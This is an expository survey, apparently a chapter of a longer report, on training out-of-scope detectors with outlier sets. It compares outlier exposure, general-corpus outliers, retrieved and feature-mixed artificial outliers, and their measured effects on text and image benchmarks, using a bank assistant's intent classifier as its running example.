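One of their experiments uses small grayscale images of clothing, with tops as the only in-scope class. Their baseline detector, Deep SVDD, learns to place the features of tops close to a central point and flags images that land far from it. A second detector, Deep SAD, also trains on known outliers and pushes them away from that point. Ye and colleagues gave it 600 outliers of a single class, or a mixture of two classes, and set every threshold to flag 5% of tops. The table gives the share of each kind of clothing that the detectors caught:

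| Novelties | No outliers | Shirts as outliers | Sneakers as outliers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |

Training on shirts helped greatly with pullovers and coats, which look like shirts. But the detector then missed most boots, which had been the easiest novelties to catch. Training on sneakers did almost no harm, but it didn't help with pullovers and coats. Ye and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much training has to change the scores. Shirts look so much like tops that separating them requires large changes, which also affect other inputs, whereas sneakers already stand out.

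Mixing the two kinds of outlier restored detection of boots and sneakers but not of trousers, which do not closely resemble shirts or sneakers. Filling one gap in an outlier set therefore does not necessarily restore detection of other novelties.

The pattern held for other detectors and data, although its size varied. In a detector that scores images by how badly a network reconstructs them, training on shirts reduced the share of boots caught from 98% to 90% and the share of trousers caught from 59% to 7%. In recordings of mobile radio signals, training Deep SAD on one narrowband attack raised detection of both narrowband attacks from almost nothing to at least 93%, but reduced detection of two wideband attacks from 99% to 38% and 50%.

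These detectors had no known classes to rely on and learned from only one or two kinds of outlier. A text classifier with a varied outlier set may be affected much less. Still, the results are a reason to avoid writing outliers about only one near-scope topic. If the bank used only questions about mortgages and loans as outliers, its assistant might miss some novelties it had caught before.

Checking for this kind of harm requires many examples of the novelties in question. Ye and colleagues derive how much test data is enough to measure, to a given accuracy, the change in the share of novelties caught. This amount grows with the inverse square of the share of novelties in the data, so it is up to 100 times as large when that share is 1% as when it is 10%.

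### Cues that have nothing to do with meaning

Text from two sources usually differs in many ways besides topic. Requests to an assistant are short and often lack punctuation, while sentences from an encyclopedia are long and carefully edited. The loss depends only on how common a text is in each set, so the detector can reduce it by using any feature that separates the sets, including length.

Suppose 95% of the bank's requests have fewer than 12 words, compared with 5% of its outliers. A network that uses only length to tell the sets apart would estimate q at 0.95 for a short text and 0.05 for a long one. If the wording makes the class clear, the formula then gives a confidence of 0.96 for the short text and 0.29 for the long one. The assistant would accept "How do I balance on the river bank?" and reject a customer's three-sentence explanation of how a card got lost. Yet the network's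 training loss would be low, because length gives the right answer for 95% of each set. Training would push the network to learn about meaning mostly through the few long requests and short outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues found in their text experiments that processing the outliers to look more like in-scope text improved detection significantly. Without that step, they write, the network may find "easy-to-learn cues" that reveal which set a text came from, which makes it a weaker detector.

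The cues that separate outliers from in-scope examples can be invisible to people. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that when developers shrink outlier photographs with a different resizing method from the one used for in-scope photographs, a yes-or-no output can reach 100% accuracy in training without learning anything that helps with new kinds of image. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other novelties. Near-perfect separation in training is therefore a reason to suspect the outliers. A later section describes tests for such cues in text.

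Making outliers similar to in-scope text in length and style removes the easiest cues, but using only difficult outliers can weaken detection of obvious novelties. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network, detection of the hardest novelties improved and detection of noise became slightly worse. For the bank, this suggests keeping some obviously foreign text, such as random characters or another language, alongside the matched questions.

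Some researchers avoid collected outliers because of these difficulties. *GAFD-CC* (2025) cites bias toward the kinds of outlier seen in training as a reason to work only with an already trained classifier. *BootOOD* (2025) creates artificial outliers from the classifier's own in-scope features, arguing that even a carefully chosen set of collected outliers may not match near-scope novelties. Neither paper supports its argument with a direct test of the bias.

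### Outliers that are in scope

The previous section showed that a mislabeled outlier can lower the detector's confidence on a valid request. The formula also shows which requests lose the most confidence. The overall share of mislabeled outliers predicts this poorly.

Suppose 10% of the outlier set is actually valid requests, in the same proportions as customers send them. For a typical request, p_out(x) is then a tenth of p_in(x), and with λ = 1 the best confidence is 1.025 / 1.1, or 93%. Even if half the outlier set were valid requests, the confidence would be 75%, still above the bank's threshold.

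Now suppose the same 10% all concern one situation, such as a card that a cash machine has swallowed. The bank treats these as lost-card requests, but they make up only 2% of its in-scope data. The best confidence for them is

(0.02 + 0.10 / 4) / (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.375.

The assistant abstains on every such request, even though lost card is still the most probable class. The bank could avoid these false alarms by lowering its threshold to just under 0.375. The mislabeled outliers would then cause misses instead, because the assistant would also accept novelties whose wording points to one class and that are up to five times as common among outliers as among in-scope texts.

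This calculation assumes perfect training, and a real network would separate swallowed cards from other lost cards less sharply. But it suggests that scattered labeling mistakes matter less than repeated mistakes about a rare kind of request. Someone who finds that 10% of a random sample of the outliers is mislabeled should therefore also check whether the mistakes share a subject.

### Extending the outlier set by computation

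Collecting outliers of every kind is impossible, so some researchers have tried to make better use of the ones they have. Two of their methods alter the outliers during training to make them as hard as possible for the current network.

*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) changes the outlier images themselves. At each training step, the program selects a fraction of the outliers and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the outlier loss. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, which makes the classifier more confident about the image. It repeats this several times, keeping each image within a fixed distance of the original, and trains the classifier on the altered images together with the unaltered outliers.

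Altering the whole batch, instead of leaving some outliers unaltered, can make detection worse than it is with ordinary outlier exposure. Very large alterations brought performance back to about the level of ordinary outlier exposure, possibly because the altered images were no longer informative.

*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theoretical upper bound on the detector's error. The bound includes the detector's error on its training data, sampling error terms that shrink as the data grows, and a term proportional to the distance between the outlier set and the real novelties. Adding more examples from the same source does not change this last term.

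The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the outliers would have to move for their distribution to match that of the novelties. In the one-number example from the first section, outliers form a bell curve around 2. Novelties around 3 are at a distance of 1, and novelties around −2 are at a distance of 4. Novelties around 6 are also at a distance of 4, but the rule "large means novel" catches nearly all of them. A large distance therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't necessarily make detection worse.

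Wang and colleagues reduce this term by training the network to do well on every distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the outlier set. The distance in the limit then falls by ρ, or to zero if it was smaller than ρ. With ρ = 1, it would fall from 1 to 0 for the novelties around 3 but only from 4 to 3 for those around −2.

A program can't check every such distribution, so it searches for the worst one by shifting the outliers' internal features. It takes ten small steps to find the shift that maximizes an outlier's loss minus a penalty for the size of the shift. It adjusts the penalty to keep the average shift close to ρ, and the network then trains on the shifted features. A larger ρ covers more possible novelties but makes the training task harder, and training failed in some tests with very large values.

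Both methods reduced the share of novelties accepted at a threshold that kept 95% of in-scope images:

| In-scope images | Ordinary outlier exposure | With altered outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Zhu and colleagues) | 13.8% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (Zhu and colleagues) | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| ImageNet (Zhu and colleagues) | 61.9% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (Wang and colleagues) | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (Wang and colleagues) | 43.1% | 29.7% |

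The gains are modest except in the last row, and most are smaller than the differences between the two papers' results for ordinary outlier exposure. Zhu and colleagues took their CIFAR outliers from Tiny ImageNet, while Wang and colleagues took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images. The results with 80 Million Tiny Images had fewer misses on CIFAR-10 but more on CIFAR-100. The papers' test novelties overlap only partly, so the outliers may not fully explain these differences, but the differences are another reason to think that the original collection matters more than how a program extends it.

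All of this evidence comes from images, and text is harder to alter gradually. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can only replace one word with another. Shifting internal features avoids this problem, because a text network also represents its input as numbers, but the result may not correspond to anything a person could write. Zhu and colleagues also assume that an altered outlier is still an outlier. This is reasonable for a photograph with some added noise, but changing one word of a text can make it false. "What's my blood pressure?" is an outlier for the bank's assistant, but replacing "blood pressure" with "balance" turns it into an ordinary request.

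## Does an ordinary text corpus work as the outlier set?

Sentences from Wikipedia or general web pages are the easiest outliers to obtain, because they exist in huge numbers and need no labels. Training on them greatly improved the detection of far text, both in the first experiments in 2018 and in a 2026 retest on pretrained networks. There is much less evidence that it helps with near-scope text, and in the retest it made some kinds of novelty harder to detect.

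### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to classify text from three datasets. 20 Newsgroups contains about 20,000 posts from 20 internet discussion groups. TREC contains 5,952 questions in 50 classes. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains film reviews, which the classifier labels as positive or negative.

The outliers came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Hendrycks and colleagues treated each sentence as one outlier, filtered out low-quality sentences and fine-tuned the classifiers with the uniform loss. They then tested each classifier on novelties from ten other sources:

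- SNLI (they used one sentence from each pair)
- Multi30K, a set of image descriptions
- WMT16, the English half of a translation test set
- IMDB film reviews
- Yelp restaurant reviews
- the five parts of the English Web Treebank: Yahoo! Answers, emails, newsgroup posts, product reviews and weblogs

The detector's score was confidence. These are the averages over the ten sources:

| In-scope texts | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with WikiText-2 | In-scope texts flagged when catching 90% of novelties |
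|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% → 4.9% |
| TREC | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% → 0.8% |
| SST | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% → 27.3% |

AUROC rose for all 30 combinations of classifier and test source, although none of the sources was an encyclopedia. SST remained the hardest. Even after training with outliers, its detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of film reviews when set to catch 90% of novelties.

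The tests were easier than the bank's problem in that most of the novel texts differed in form from the known classes. Every text in TREC is a question, and encyclopedias contain few questions, so a network could reduce its outlier loss by treating anything that is not a question as novel. This rule would also work on image descriptions, restaurant reviews and most of the other test sources, but it would not help with a question that belongs to none of the 50 classes. The lowest AUROC for TREC after training with outliers was 97.7%, on Yahoo! Answers, which probably contains more questions than most of the other sources.

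For SST, some of the gain came from flagging text that the classifier could have labeled correctly. IMDB reviews are also film reviews, but the test counted them as novelties, and training on WikiText-2 raised the AUROC on them from 54.3% to 85.9%. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that recurrent networks trained on SST labeled 78% to 82% of IMDB reviews correctly. Flagging IMDB reviews would therefore discard many correct answers, as with the Yelp reviews in the first section.

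### Language models as detectors

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the method on detectors without classes. They trained two language models on Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text, one to predict the next word and the other to predict the next character. The novelty score was the average number of bits per word or character. A word with a predicted probability of 1/8 contributes 3 bits, so text that the model predicts badly gets a high score.

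Each test passage was 70 words or 150 characters long. The models started every passage with an empty memory, because carrying information over from earlier passages would have made novelties much easier to detect. The novelties were the five parts of the English Web Treebank, and the outliers again came from WikiText-2.

| Model | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with WikiText-2 | In-scope passages flagged when catching 90% of novelties |
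|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 81.2% | 99.2% | 48.5% → 1.0% |
| Characters | 77.5% | 86.3% | 99.0% → 89.4% |

The word model became an excellent detector. The character model's AUROC improved by almost 9 points, but it still had to flag every newspaper passage to catch 90% of weblog passages.

For the character model, Hendrycks and colleagues converted WikiText-2 to lowercase and removed characters that do not occur in their version of Penn Treebank. Without this step, the model could have identified a passage as an outlier from a single capital letter.

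### Which corpus to use

WikiText-2 does not seem to have any special advantage. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced it with books from Project Gutenberg for SST, the average AUROC was 90.1% instead of 89.3%. The two corpora differ considerably in vocabulary and style, but both consist mainly of edited prose on many subjects. This was also only one comparison, on one classifier. (The detailed SST results give an average of 90.07% below ten rows that actually average 89.3%, so the printed average probably belongs to the Gutenberg experiment.)

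Preparing the corpus may matter more than choosing it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that making the outliers look more like in-scope text improved detection "significantly" by removing easy cues, but they give no figures for the gain. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) raises a similar concern for images, warning that detectors trained on outliers from a separate dataset tend to overfit the differences between the datasets.

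If the bank used raw Wikipedia sentences as outliers, the detector would mostly learn to accept short questions in the first person. Short questions from a public question-and-answer site would work better, with the same capitalization and punctuation as the bank's requests. The bank should also keep some text that is clearly unlike its requests, because concentrating on the hardest outliers slightly weakened detection of noise (see the previous section).

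A small, varied sample may be enough. In the image experiments, fine-tuning often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, and limiting the outliers to 50,000 images made almost no difference. Variety mattered more than quantity. Using 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which cover only ten classes, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

Yao and colleagues later varied size and variety separately, starting with about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Reducing the collection to 10% of its size while keeping all the classes had little effect on detection. When they kept the size at 10% and reduced the number of classes in steps to 100, detection became significantly worse. If text behaves the same way, the bank would do better to collect 2,000 questions on hundreds of subjects than 20,000 on a few.

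### Real and synthetic outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded in 2018 that real, varied outliers work better than synthetic ones, but their evidence came entirely from images. Besides the noisy photographs described in the previous section, they tested a more sophisticated method that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The GAN was trained alongside the classifier and produced images near the boundary of what the classifier recognized.

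| In-scope images | AUROC without outliers | With GAN images | With GAN images, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised AUROC slightly, but the share of in-scope images flagged when catching 95% of novelties also rose, from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning with real photographs lowered that share to 11.8%. The networks in the last column had trained on both kinds of outlier, so the experiment shows that adding real outliers to synthetic ones helped a lot. It did not test real outliers alone on the same network.

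Hendrycks and colleagues left text out of this comparison because GANs of that kind could not generate it reliably. Modern language models can write a fluent request on almost any subject, so the 2018 result is weak evidence about them. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) still concludes that real outliers can give better performance, but the earlier generators it describes mostly worked in low-dimensional feature spaces instead of writing text. A later section compares Wikipedia sentences with outliers written by language models.

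### What pretraining changed

The recurrent networks used in 2018 learned almost everything from a few thousand labeled texts. Pretraining alone makes BERT and RoBERTa much better at detecting text that is very unlike the labeled data.

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues tested this on SST without any outliers, using confidence as the score. Averaged over five other corpora, the AUROC was 49% and 60% for two recurrent networks but 88% to 89% for BERT and RoBERTa. Three of the five corpora had also appeared in the 2018 tests, which allows a rough comparison of pretraining with outlier exposure:

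| Novelties | Recurrent network, no outliers | Recurrent network, WikiText-2 | BERT Base, no outliers | RoBERTa, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7% | 86.8% | 92% | 92% |
| Multi30K | 58.5% | 88.3% | 93% | 89% |
| WMT16 | 60.2% | 92.9% | 85% | 83% |

The two studies prepared SST and SNLI slightly differently, so small gaps between their results mean little. But on these corpora, pretraining without outliers gave about the same average AUROC as outlier exposure without pretraining.

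The amount of text alone does not explain this, since the word vectors in one of the recurrent networks came from about 840 billion words and word fragments, compared with about 3 billion for BERT. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues suggest that the variety of the pretraining data and the training method may both contribute, but they do not have a complete explanation.

Pretrained models still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the novelties, BERT Base had to flag 33% of in-scope reviews and RoBERTa 43%. Novelties that resemble in-scope text are even harder to detect. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) used BERT's internal features to detect novelties without training on outliers. With the best single layer, the AUROC was 92.7% for SST but only 64.6% for CLINC150, where the novelties are other requests to an assistant. In one comparison, all three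 detectors accepted the out-of-scope request "what oil is best for chicken".

### General corpora with pretrained networks

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested web text as outliers for two transformers, the same type of network as BERT. One summarized news articles and the other translated English into French. The researchers left both transformers unchanged and trained only a detector on their internal features.

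AP-OOD computes a squared distance d² between a text and the in-scope texts. Earlier detectors averaged the features of all the words first, which can hide unusual words. AP-OOD instead learns how much weight to give each word. During training with outliers, the loss is d² for an in-scope text and −λ log(1 − e^(−d²)) for an outlier, where λ is a weight. With λ = 1, the loss is 2.35 for an outlier at d² = 0.1 but only 0.05 for one at d² = 3, so training moves outliers away from the in-scope texts.

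The summarizer's in-scope texts were BBC news articles, and the outliers were 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. The novelties were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 news publications, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. With the threshold set to keep 95% of in-scope texts, training on the C4 texts reduced the share of novelties accepted from 4.7% to 0.1%. The average AUROC rose from 98.9% to 99.9%.

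C4 made a larger difference for a weaker detector. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 75.8% without outliers, and Deep SAD reached 99.3% with them. These articles cover the same kinds of subject as the BBC's, which suggests that general text can help detect a change of source as well as topic. But C4 covers so much of the web that it may include articles from the same publishers.

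Three of the four detectors that used outliers were nearly perfect on Reddit posts and dialogues when given only eight outliers. On the news articles, AP-OOD kept improving as the number of outliers grew.

Flagging unfamiliar news sources makes more sense here than flagging IMDB reviews did in the SST tests, because a summarizer can fail on articles from a new source. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summarizer trained on BBC articles often produced "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

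Translation gave more mixed results. The outliers were 100,000 texts from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages. Averaged over eight kinds of novelty, the AUROC rose from 74.8% to 88.3%, but the gains were very uneven:

| Novelties | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with ParaCrawl | Novelties accepted when keeping 95% of in-scope texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (one of three sets) | 56.4% | 89.9% | 95% → 63% |
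| Koran translations | 78.5% | 98.0% | 91% → 12% |
| Film and television subtitles | 87.4% | 95.4% | 66% → 29% |
| Computing | 95.6% | 97.4% | 22% → 17% |
| Medicine | 80.2% | 81.3% | 62% → 80% |
| Law | 63.2% | 60.3% | 89% → 96% |

The fall in AUROC for legal text is within the variation between training runs, but the increases in wrongly accepted medical and legal texts are much larger. A bank that looked only at the average would miss these increases and conclude that training on ParaCrawl had clearly succeeded.

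Another detector did even worse on legal text, with an AUROC of 30.1%, far below chance. It compares a text's distance from the in-scope texts with its distance from the outliers. A similar detector that used no outliers scored 60.5%. A likely explanation is that the in-scope data includes parliamentary proceedings and United Nations documents. Legal text resembles these more than it resembles ordinary web pages, so the detector tends to accept it as in-scope.

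The main finding of 2018, that outliers from a general corpus can improve detection of text from other sources, therefore still holds for pretrained networks. But the improvement is not reliable for every source. Hofmann and colleagues call the choice of outliers crucial because it determines where the detector's boundary lies, and they note that much of the text a system might plausibly receive remains untested.

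### Near-scope text

Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that real, varied outliers are enough, without careful selection of examples close to the in-scope data, but their own results included exceptions. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, training on outliers from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, raised the average AUROC from 66.5% to 90.6%. But when the novelties were photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as novelties, training on outliers barely changed the AUROC, from 75.4% to 75.7%.

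Pretraining does not remove this problem. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to distinguish closely related classes, and used other classes from the same dataset as near novelties. Ordinary outlier exposure and the energy loss both made these novelties harder to detect than they were without outliers. Mixing in-scope images with outliers during training improved detection of both near and far novelties.

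Outliers closer to the training data seem to help more. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with three outlier sets and tested them on Tiny ImageNet. A set of images close to CIFAR-100 gave the best detection, followed by CIFAR-10 and then photographs of house numbers. All three gave better detection than training without outliers.

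With a pretrained network, a few outliers of exactly the right kind can be enough. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a pretrained image transformer to detect CIFAR-10 images as novelties, with CIFAR-100 in scope. The AUROC was 96% without training outliers, 98.7% with one example from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and 99.5% with ten examples per class. These outliers came from the same classes as the test novelties, so ten random images might not help as much. The result still suggests that the bank could gain more from a few real out-of-scope requests than from thousands of Wikipedia sentences, provided that later novelties resemble those requests.

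Suitable corpora are also not always available. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of translation from a less widely spoken language, for which a large and varied collection may not exist. In *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) need no outlier corpus because they make outliers from in-scope texts by masking words related to the known classes.

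## Can outliers come from a few real requests, or from altered in-scope ones?

Developers can use either source. Real out-of-scope requests have the right length and style, but they are slow to collect and cover only the subjects somebody thought of. Altered in-scope requests take almost no work to produce and stay close to the system's own classes, where general corpora help least, but many are unlike anything a customer would send. The main experiments use intent classifiers, which have one class, called an *intent*, for each action the system supports, such as showing a balance.

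### Collecting real requests

Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to write the requests in CLINC150. Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope requests came from workers who tried to write a request for one of the 150 intents but produced one that matched none of them. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts about subjects from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four requests per prompt. The in-scope requests were written in much the same way, so differences in style are of little help to a detector.

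Only about 69% of the requests written for the out-of-scope prompts were actually out of scope. With 150 intents, workers can easily write a request that matches one by accident. A worker may not know, for example, that "is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator" belongs to a supported intent. Somebody who knows all the intents therefore has to check every request. If the bank skipped this step, in-scope requests could make up nearly a third of its outliers.

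Larson and colleagues kept 1,000 of the out-of-scope requests for testing and 100 for validation. That left 100 for training, the same number as for each intent. All requests from one prompt went into the same part, so a detector could not score well just by remembering a prompt. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, no training outliers | 96.2% | 52.3% |
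| Reject class, 100 outliers | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Reject class, 250 outliers | 96.7% | 59.2% |

With 100 outliers, the detector was worse than a simple threshold. The reject class had to cover everything outside the known intents with no more examples than a single intent had. Adding 150 outliers raised recall by 19 points, probably because they covered new subjects. The outliers' larger share of the training data seems a less likely reason, because halving the in-scope requests also doubled that share but left BERT's recall almost unchanged, at 40.9%.

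Adding Wikipedia sentences to the few real outliers did not reliably improve detection. Larson and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no detector on 15,000 in-scope requests, the 250 outliers and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences. With BERT, it caught 40.4% of novelties. A version trained on the 250 outliers and only 1,000 in-scope requests caught 46.5%, but was less accurate on in-scope requests. Because the two versions also used different amounts of in-scope data, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Wikipedia sentences. Some other networks caught more novelties with the Wikipedia version, and others caught fewer.

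For an assistant with a narrow scope, most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are far from anything it handles. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found four related to banking and none related to credit cards. They then built a harder test by removing five of the 15 banking intents, choosing ones that resembled the intents they kept. RoBERTa, trained on five examples per remaining intent and no outliers, caught 97.0% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests but only 78.4% of requests for the removed banking intents. A bank that trained its detector on CLINC150's outliers would mostly be using novelties that are already easy to catch. It would do better to collect requests for banking services it does not offer.

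### Finding more text like the real requests

A small collection of real outliers can serve as a seed for a larger one. Chen and Yu (2021), in *GOLD*, start with real out-of-scope requests equal in number to 1% of the in-scope training examples. Their program then extends the set in three steps:

1. For each seed, it searches other collections of questions and conversations for similar sentences. "Do you know if it will rain on Friday?" might retrieve "Will it rain that day?"
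2. It puts a retrieved sentence into the seed's conversation in place of something the user said.
3. Three detectors trained without outliers vote on the new conversation, and the program keeps it if at least two judge it out of scope.

Chen and Yu used 24 new examples per seed and tested the method on two sets of conversations with assistants, STAR and FLOW, and one set of single commands, ROSTD. The table gives the AUROC:

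| Dataset | Best detector without outliers | Extended seeds | All available real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 80.0% | 86.8% | 98.7% |
| FLOW | 72.2% | 80.2% | 89.3% |
| ROSTD | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The last column uses between 1,248 and 4,499 real outliers per dataset. Extending a small seed set gave well under half of the full collection's improvement on STAR and slightly under half on FLOW.

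The retrieved sentences that worked best were related to the seeds but were not close paraphrases of them. On FLOW, the AUROC was 80.2% with sentences retrieved using a simple word-vector similarity measure, 77.7% with sentences retrieved using a network trained to find paraphrases, and 76.9% with random sentences. Chen and Yu suspect that near-copies make the detector fit the same few examples repeatedly.

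More retrieved text did not make up for fewer real requests. When Chen and Yu halved the number of seeds and retrieved twice as many sentences for each, the AUPR on STAR fell from 38.9% to 19.8%, even though the number of added examples stayed the same. (The paper labels these figures AUROC, but they fit its AUPR results.) The retrieved sentences represent novelties similar to the seeds, so if none of a bank's seeds concerns mortgages, nothing directs the search toward mortgage questions. The seeds in these experiments came from the same datasets as the test novelties, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of novelty.

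### Mixing the features of two intents

Developers with no real outliers can make artificial ones from the classifier's internal features. Zhan, Liang and colleagues introduced a popular recipe for this in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021). BERT represents each request as a list of 768 numbers. At each training step, the program picks pairs of requests with different intents and computes a weighted average of their lists:

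h_out = θ × h_β + (1 − θ) × h_α.

Here h_α and h_β are the two lists, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose BERT used only two numbers per request and represented a balance request as (4, 0) and a transfer as (0, 4). With a weight of 0.25 on the transfer, the mixed outlier is (3, 1). This outlier has no text, but the classifier's last layers take only the numbers as input.

The second source of outliers is about half a million open-domain sentences from the question-answering dataset SQuAD 2.0 and from Yelp and IMDB reviews. Each training step uses roughly one open-domain sentence and four mixed outliers for every in-scope request. All the outliers get the reject label. BERT and the classifier train together, so the features being mixed change during training. In use, the system picks the class with the highest probability and needs no threshold.

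Zhan and colleagues tested the two sources separately on CLINC150. They treated a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known. The novelties were requests for the remaining intents, plus all 1,200 out-of-scope requests. The table gives the F1 score for novelties, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The last column is a baseline, calculated for a detector that flags every request.

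| Known intents | Open-domain sentences only | Mixed features only | Both | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 28.8% | 85.0% | 90.3% | 75.4% |
| 75% | 48.3% | 80.4% | 86.3% | about 58% |

The baseline is high because, with 25% of intents known, the test contains 4,560 novelties and only 1,140 in-scope requests. Flagging every request as novel gives 80% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 88.9%. The result for mixed features in that row is therefore weak evidence. The row with 75% of intents known is more informative, and there mixing clearly helped much more than open-domain sentences did.

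The test also favors outliers made by mixing the features of known intents. With 25% of intents known, almost three-quarters of the novelties are requests for the removed intents, which come from the same ten domains as the known ones, so their features may well lie between those of known intents. Open-domain sentences from reviews and encyclopedia articles are much farther away. Their source hardly mattered when Zhan and colleagues also used mixed outliers. Replacing the original sentences with programming questions or banking requests changed accuracy by less than one point.

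A weighted average of two points lies on the line between them. Mixing can therefore represent a request that combines parts of two intents, but not one whose features lie outside the region that the known intents span. If a mortgage question had the features (6, −3), no mixture of the balance request and the transfer request could produce them.

Some valid requests may also lie between intents. "Send 200 to savings and tell me what's left" combines a transfer with a balance check, so training on mixtures of the two could make the bank's assistant reject it. Zhan and colleagues found that accuracy on Banking77, a dataset of 77 banking intents, dropped significantly when they used 5,000 mixed outliers per step with only 100 in-scope requests. They suggest a similar explanation, that some mixtures may have fallen inside a known class. But this 50-to-1 ratio also has much the same effect as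 a very large λ and could cause false alarms by itself.

### Two later versions of the mixing recipe

*Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two sources of outliers but changes the rest of the detector. Its system, DETER, represents each request with two frozen networks. One is a general sentence encoder, and the other was trained to reconstruct damaged sentences from CLINC150 without using their labels. To make outliers, DETER mixes the combined features of requests with different intents and adds questions from SQuAD 2.0. About 500 outliers of each kind worked best. Training changes 1.6 million weights, compared with 125 million in the original method. DETER also rejects any request whose highest probability is below 0.7.

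*DROID* (2025) is an extended version of DETER. It first passes the output of each encoder through a small trainable network and then mixes the results. These are the F1 scores on CLINC150, with novelties first and known intents second:

| Known intents | Original mixing method | DETER | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90.3% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 92.2% | 98.6% / 94.0% |
| 50% | 84.3% / 81.5% | 96.3% / 92.0% | 96.5% / 93.8% |
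| 75% | 79.6% / 86.7% | 92.5% / 92.2% | 92.5% / 93.2% |

The figures for the original method come from the later papers, and those for novelties are somewhat lower than Zhan and colleagues reported. DROID did not improve on DETER everywhere. On Banking77, its average F1 for novelties was 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for DETER.

These scores may overstate what artificial outliers can do. Zawbaa and colleagues write that "unselected intents", the removed intents that supply most of the test novelties, also served as out-of-scope examples during training and validation. *DROID* also lists requests for removed intents in its table of training data, although its description of the method mentions only mixed features and SQuAD questions. If the detectors trained on these requests, they had already seen the kinds of novelty they were tested on. *DROID* also states that the threshold was set using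 only in-scope data, but its data table includes 221 open-domain texts for that purpose.

Much of the improvement comes from the encoders. Zawbaa and colleagues tested DETER on Banking77 with 25% of the intents known. When they replaced the encoder adapted to CLINC150 with one that was not, F1 fell from 97.9% to 89.8% for novelties and from 87.5% to 65.6% for known intents. The number of artificial outliers mattered less. On CLINC150 and Banking77, DROID's F1 for novelties was typically between 95% and 98% even with few outliers, in tests that used as few as ten of each kind.

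A recent detector gets fairly close without training on outliers. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, use a small frozen encoder and divide the requests for each intent into two clusters. Each cluster gets a boundary with radius

r = μ + λσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the requests' distances from the cluster's center. In this formula, λ sets the width of the boundary. The detector flags a request that falls outside every boundary. On CLINC150, the F1 for novelties was 95.0%, 92.0% and 87.1% with 25%, 50% and 75% of intents known. That is 3.6 to 5.4 points below DROID. The F1 for known intents was much lower, between 66% and 80%. The two papers split the data differently and use different encoders, so the gap does not show how much the outliers contributed. Xu, Kang and Lü also used some out-of-scope examples to choose λ, so their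 detector did not do entirely without them.

Using SQuAD questions along with mixed features as outliers covers some text far from the known intents and some novelties between them. It does not cover near-scope requests that lie beyond the known intents, which could include a question about mortgage rates.

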